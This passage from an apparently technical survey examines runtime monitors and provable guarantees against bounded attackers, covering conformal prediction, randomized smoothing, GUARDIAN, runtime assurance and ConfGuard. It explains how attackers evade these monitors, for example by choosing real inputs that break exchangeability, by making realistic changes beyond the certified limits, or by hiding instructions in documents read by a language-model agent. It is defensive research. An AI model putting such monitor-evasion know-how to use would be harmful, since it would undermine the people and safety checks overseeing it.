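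A monitor could paraphrase each question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that equivalent prompts can produce very different distributions of answers, and that sampling answers across several paraphrases improves calibration without reducing accuracy. If a wrong answer is stable only under the attacker's exact wording, the model's answers to the paraphrases should disagree. But Obadinma and Zhu's results suggest that paraphrasing can itself shift confidence considerably, so the designer would have to set the threshold on paraphrased questions too.

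Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, found that combining entropy, uncertainty and geometric features protected models better than using any one of them alone. They measured accuracy and how often attacks succeeded, so the gains don't directly show how many confident errors would remain.

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a training penalty for answers that are confident but fragile:

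max(0, S(x) − λ · H(x))

Here S(x) measures how much small changes to the input x can alter the model's distribution of answers, H(x) is the entropy of that distribution, and λ is a constant. The penalty applies when the answer is sensitive to such changes but entropy is low, and training can reduce it by making the model either less sensitive or less certain. A model that gives the same wrong answer with high confidence under every rewording has low S and H, so it gets almost no penalty.

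## Monitors that assume a bounded attacker and prove a guarantee

Testing a monitor shows only how it performs against the attacks someone tried, and stronger attacks have overturned many good results. Some researchers instead assume a limit on the attacker and prove what the system will do within it. Most of these proofs assume a limit on how much the attacker can change an input, and realistic changes often exceed it.

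### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's outputs into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. With 99 such examples and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Give each calibration example a score that is high when the classifier fits the true label badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability of the true label.
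2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and output all the labels that score at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the classifier gives a new image probabilities of 0.70 for "dog", 0.20 for "cat" and 0.10 for "deer". The scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, so the output is the set {dog, cat}.

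The new image's true label also has a score, making 100 in all. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, which puts it at or below the threshold. For n examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof doesn't require an accurate classifier, but a poor one produces larger sets.

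Researchers call the 90% "coverage". This conformal coverage differs from a monitor's coverage, which is the share of inputs it accepts. A simple monitor could accept only inputs whose set contains a single label. The guarantee doesn't directly limit the error rate on accepted inputs, because it averages over all inputs. If half of all inputs get a single label, up to 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong with conformal coverage still at 90%.

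### Real inputs can break the guarantee

The proof depends on exchangeability. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) defines examples as exchangeable if reordering them, including the new one, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This means the new input may differ from the calibration examples only by chance.

An attacker can violate this assumption by choosing which real images to submit, without altering any of them. About one ordinary image in ten has a true label outside its conformal set, so someone who tests 22 labelled images has a 90% chance of finding at least one. Submitting only such images can reduce conformal coverage to zero. Their scores no longer have random ranks, because the attacker chose the images for their high scores. Getting past a monitor that accepts only single-label sets takes more searching, because the set must contain exactly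 one label and that label must be wrong.

Staying on the data manifold therefore doesn't restore the guarantee, which depends on how often each input occurs.

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for inputs that arrive in sequence. The method reaches its target coverage even when an adversary chooses the data, because it receives the true label after each prediction and adjusts. The guarantee covers the overall frequency of errors, so an attacker who needs one particular mistake may still be able to cause it.

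### Enlarging the threshold

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to altered inputs. Suppose no change of size δ or less can raise a label's score by more than M. If the true label scored at or below the threshold q on the original image, it scores at or below q + M after the attack. Using q + M as the threshold therefore keeps conformal coverage at 90% or more.

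For an ordinary network, M is unknown and may be large. Gendler and colleagues obtained a usable value with randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) had used to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same under small changes. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and averaged the scores. They then applied Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and proved that an attack can raise the result by at most

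M = δ/σ

The CIFAR-10 experiments used δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, so M is 0.5. For a threshold of 0.85 on the averaged score, Φ⁻¹(0.85) is about 1.04. Adding 0.5 and converting back with Φ gives 0.94. A label then needs an average probability of only about 0.06 to enter the set, instead of 0.15. If the probabilities in the earlier example were averages, "deer" would join "dog" and "cat".

The table shows conformal coverage under attack, in per cent, for a target of 90%. The first two columns of results are from Gendler and colleagues. The last two are from a rerun of their method by Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*.

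| Dataset (number of labels) | Ordinary method | Smoothed scores, ordinary threshold | Smoothed scores, enlarged threshold | Average labels per set, enlarged threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 27.3 | 86.8 | 93.5 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 29.2 | 87.1 | 93.4 | 14.3 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 38.0 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 16.6 |

Smoothing alone prevented most of the loss. It works well only with a network trained on noisy images, and this training reduced accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 89.9% to 75.2%. With a network trained on clean images, the sets contained nine of the ten labels on average.

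Yan and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which uses the exact average over all possible noise. A computer can average only a finite number of noisy copies, and the proof didn't account for the resulting error. Their correction uses the finite average as the score and allows for the sampling error twice, once for the original image and once for the attacked one. With 256 copies, each allowance is 0.116. In the example above, the first allowance raises the threshold from 0.85 to 0.966, the enlargement for the attack raises it to 0.990, and the second allowance raises it to 1.106. No score can exceed 1, so every label enters the set.

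The same thing happened in their experiments. The corrected version of the original method returned every label for every image, whether there were 10, 100 or 1,000 labels, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the user no information. Rescaling the scores before smoothing them reduced the average to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the average was 59, and occasional runs still returned every label.

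### Guarantees from a single noisy copy

Later work has mainly reduced the cost. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add noise to each image only once. Their proof concerns the probability that the final set contains the true label, so they don't have to estimate an average score. If this probability is p without an attack, then an attack of size r can reduce it to no less than

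Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

To guarantee 90% under an attack of size 0.25 with σ = 0.5, the designer therefore aims for 96.3% on unattacked images. The method took under three minutes on 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model, compared with almost six hours for an earlier method that used 128 noisy copies per image.

The sets still grow quickly with the size of the attack. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, they contained an average of 2.9 labels for attacks up to 0.12, 3.7 for 0.25 and 5.3 for 0.5. At 0.75 they contained all ten, probably because the calibration set had only about 205 images. The method would have had to aim for 99.7% coverage on unattacked images, which with so few images requires a threshold above the highest calibration score.

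On ImageNet, with a ResNet and a permitted attack of only 0.06, 13.9% of the sets had a single label, so a monitor that accepts only single-label sets would pass more than 86% of ordinary images to a person.

The guarantee that needs less computation is weaker in one respect, because it holds on average over the random noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed, so the system must draw new noise after the attacker has chosen the input.

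Other methods do not add noise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses software that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate, and calculates how far ordinary conformal coverage can fall, for all attack sizes at once. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, these two approaches handle attacks about a tenth as large as those smoothing can handle. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that controlling losses other than missing the true label requires a worst-case calculation for every calibration example.

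### GUARDIAN

A robot or vehicle has to act even when it is unsure, so a set of possible answers is useful only if some action is safe for all of them. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a safety filter built on this principle. The filter protects systems in which a neural network estimates the state, such as position and heading, from a camera or other sensor, and a separate controller plans an action from that estimate.

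Before the system runs, a calculation called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns a value V to every state. V is zero or more if the system can stay safe from that state whatever disturbances occur, and negative if it can't. At each moment, the filter then works as follows:

1. Take the observation, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε in each value, and form the range of all original observations that are possible given this limit.
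2. Use verification software to compute bounds on the network's estimate over this whole range.
3. Widen the bounds by the largest error the network makes on unattacked observations. The result is a box X that must contain the true state.
4. For the planned action u, find the worst result over all states s in the box and all disturbances d:

Φ(X, u) = min V(next state from s, u and d)

5. If this is zero or more, carry out the planned action. Otherwise, choose the action that makes the worst result as good as possible.

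The filter doesn't use the network's own confidence, so an attack that raises confidence gains nothing while it stays within ε.

The proof that the system stays safe needs two further assumptions. First, near the edge of the safe region, steering in one direction must be safe for every state under consideration. Second, the box must be small enough for the first assumption to apply. On a runway, for example, there would be no correct direction to turn if the box reached both edges. A designer can check the first assumption in advance, but the system has to check the second as it runs.

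Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The network estimated its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.021. An attack steered the aircraft off the runway when the filter was off, but not when it was on. All 100,000 other paths they simulated that were consistent with the attacked observations also stayed on the runway. For about three metres the box extended beyond the runway's edge, but the filter commanded a full right turn, which was the safe direction for every state in the box.

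In another simulation, vehicles located themselves by their distances from four landmarks. A standard filter that treated the position estimate as correct let some vehicles leave the safe area, while GUARDIAN kept all of them inside. GUARDIAN also intervened more strongly where the landmark layout made the estimate easier to manipulate. In a third test, on a system with a single state variable, three existing filters that allow for measurement error failed when the error was large, and GUARDIAN did not.

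Each decision took 0.032 seconds in the taxiing test, well within the time step of 0.1 seconds. The advance calculation is the main obstacle to larger systems, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. The images were also tiny, and the proof covers only systems with one control input, although the landmark problem could be split into two such systems.

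### Attacks on the monitor's measurements

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines when any monitor can guarantee safety against a bounded attacker. Runtime assurance pairs a learned controller with a simpler, verified fallback, and a monitor switches to the fallback when the system nears an unsafe state. Al-Eryani studied mobile networks, where many of the monitor's measurements come from phones that an attacker may control.

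Suppose that an attacker controls q measurement channels and that the measurements are free of noise. A monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting the controller unnecessarily only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining ones still determine whether the system is safe. For example, if two sensors measure the same quantity and the attacker controls one of them, one may give a safe reading and the other an unsafe one. No monitor can tell which is correct, however good its model. With three sensors, the two that the attacker doesn't control agree, so the monitor can rely on the reading they share.

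The condition is easier to meet because the monitor doesn't need to recover the full state. On Al-Eryani's test network, a monitor that had to recover the full state could tolerate one corrupted channel, while a monitor that only had to detect an outage in a cell could tolerate two. Adding three counters that no attacker could influence raised the outage monitor's tolerance from two to six. When too few channels are reliable, the best monitor acts on the whole set of states that fit the measurements, as GUARDIAN does.

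An attacker may not have to falsify anything. A phone's owner can deliberately create a poor connection, which the phone then reports accurately, and every authentication check will pass. Because the monitor receives accurate data about the system's state, it can switch to the fallback in time to keep the system safe, but the attacker has still forced the switch.

### A conformal interval as a reference

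*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses conformal prediction without relying on its coverage under attack. Its monitor protects a language-model agent that schedules maintenance based partly on a network's estimate of an engine's remaining life. The conformal interval extends a fixed distance on either side of the estimate.

The monitor checks the interval and the estimate against physical facts. Remaining life can't be negative, can't increase, and can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle of use. The monitor compares each new estimate with those it has accepted for the same engine, and calls a person if the difference is too large. A second check compares the agent's decision about urgency with the one a fixed rule derives from the interval.

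The guarantee concerns false alarms on unattacked engines. The designer chooses the expected share of readings sent to a person. For a 5% target, the designer calibrates the threshold on the complete histories of at least 19 engines. In tests on simulated engine data, the actual share was 2.7%. The monitor cut what Arunkumar and colleagues call a covert attacker's reach from 0.529 to 0.046 on healthy engines, and from 0.151 to zero for attacks that hid a coming failure. These reductions were measured only for particular attacks, but the attacker knew the monitor's rules and thresholds.

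Making the sensor data look realistic helps an attacker little, because the monitor tests whether the estimate is physically possible. A wrong estimate that fits the engine's history would still pass. The monitor also misses instructions hidden in a document if they leave the urgency unchanged but corrupt other parts of the work order.

### Small limits and large realistic changes

The guarantees differ in what they assume about the attacker, and each leaves some realistic attacks uncovered.

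| Approach | Assumption | What the proof covers | A realistic attack outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | New inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data | The true label is in 90% of sets | Choosing a real image with a high score |
| Robust conformal prediction | The same, followed by a change of limited size | The same under attack | A new pose or new lighting |
| GUARDIAN | Limited change to each observed value and limited ordinary error | The system stays safe | A real scene that the network misreads by more than the assumed error |
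| Runtime assurance | At most q false channels and no noise | A monitor can keep the system safe | False reports from more than q channels |
| ConfGuard | Unattacked engines resemble the calibration engines | The expected rate of false alarms | A wrong estimate that fits the engine's history |

The limits on the attacker's changes in robust conformal prediction are very small compared with changes along the data manifold. They apply to the total Euclidean change, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, a limit of 0.125 allows a change of about 0.6 grey levels per colour value. Brightening the photograph by 10 levels is a change of 2.2, or 17 times that limit.

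More noise would allow a larger limit, but covering a change of 2.2 with M still at 0.5 would require a σ of about 4.3, which would obscure the picture. In Gendler and colleagues' tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already fallen to 48% at σ = 1.

Gendler and colleagues state that their guarantee requires a known limit on the size of the attack and a test image that, before the attack, is exchangeable with the calibration images. An attacker who only selects a real image makes a change of size zero, which is within any limit, but the selection violates exchangeability. For GUARDIAN, an unusual shadow on the runway would also count as a change of size zero. The network's error on this real image could exceed the bound from calibration, and then the box may not contain the aircraft.

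*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) limits how far the whole distribution of inputs may shift, rather than how far one input may change, and tests this on image corruptions such as fog. The prediction sets grow steeply as the permitted shift increases, and an attacker who submits only the worst inputs causes a very large shift. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) seeks an exact guarantee for network traffic by computing scores only from features that the attacker can't change. Photographs have no obvious equivalent of these features, since an attacker who controls the image can change every pixel.

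### Guarantees over a latent space

A limit on latent coordinates fits realistic changes better, because a new pose or new lighting can be a short step in latent space. A proof would show that the system behaves correctly for every image the decoder produces from a given range of latent positions. Katz and colleagues took this approach in 2022, using a generative model to verify a controller for the taxiing problem in the aircraft example. Rober and colleagues took their network from that work.

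Such a proof doesn't cover real images that the generative model can't produce. To cover them, the designer has to know how far a real image can be from the nearest generated one and prove that the system also tolerates pixel changes of that size. The imperfect CIFAR-10 generator in the earlier example needed an allowance of about 1.1. Zargarbashi and colleagues' sets already contained every label at 0.75, so adding their guarantee to a latent one would currently give no useful answer.

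The decoder can also change an image's true label within the permitted range, as happened in some of Stutz and colleagues' attacks. A proof that the classifier's answer stays the same would then guarantee a mistake on the changed image. Latent positions that correspond to no real image are less harmful because they only make the proof stricter than it needs to be. An attacker can also look for an image on which the decoder's error is larger than the designer estimated from a sample of real images.
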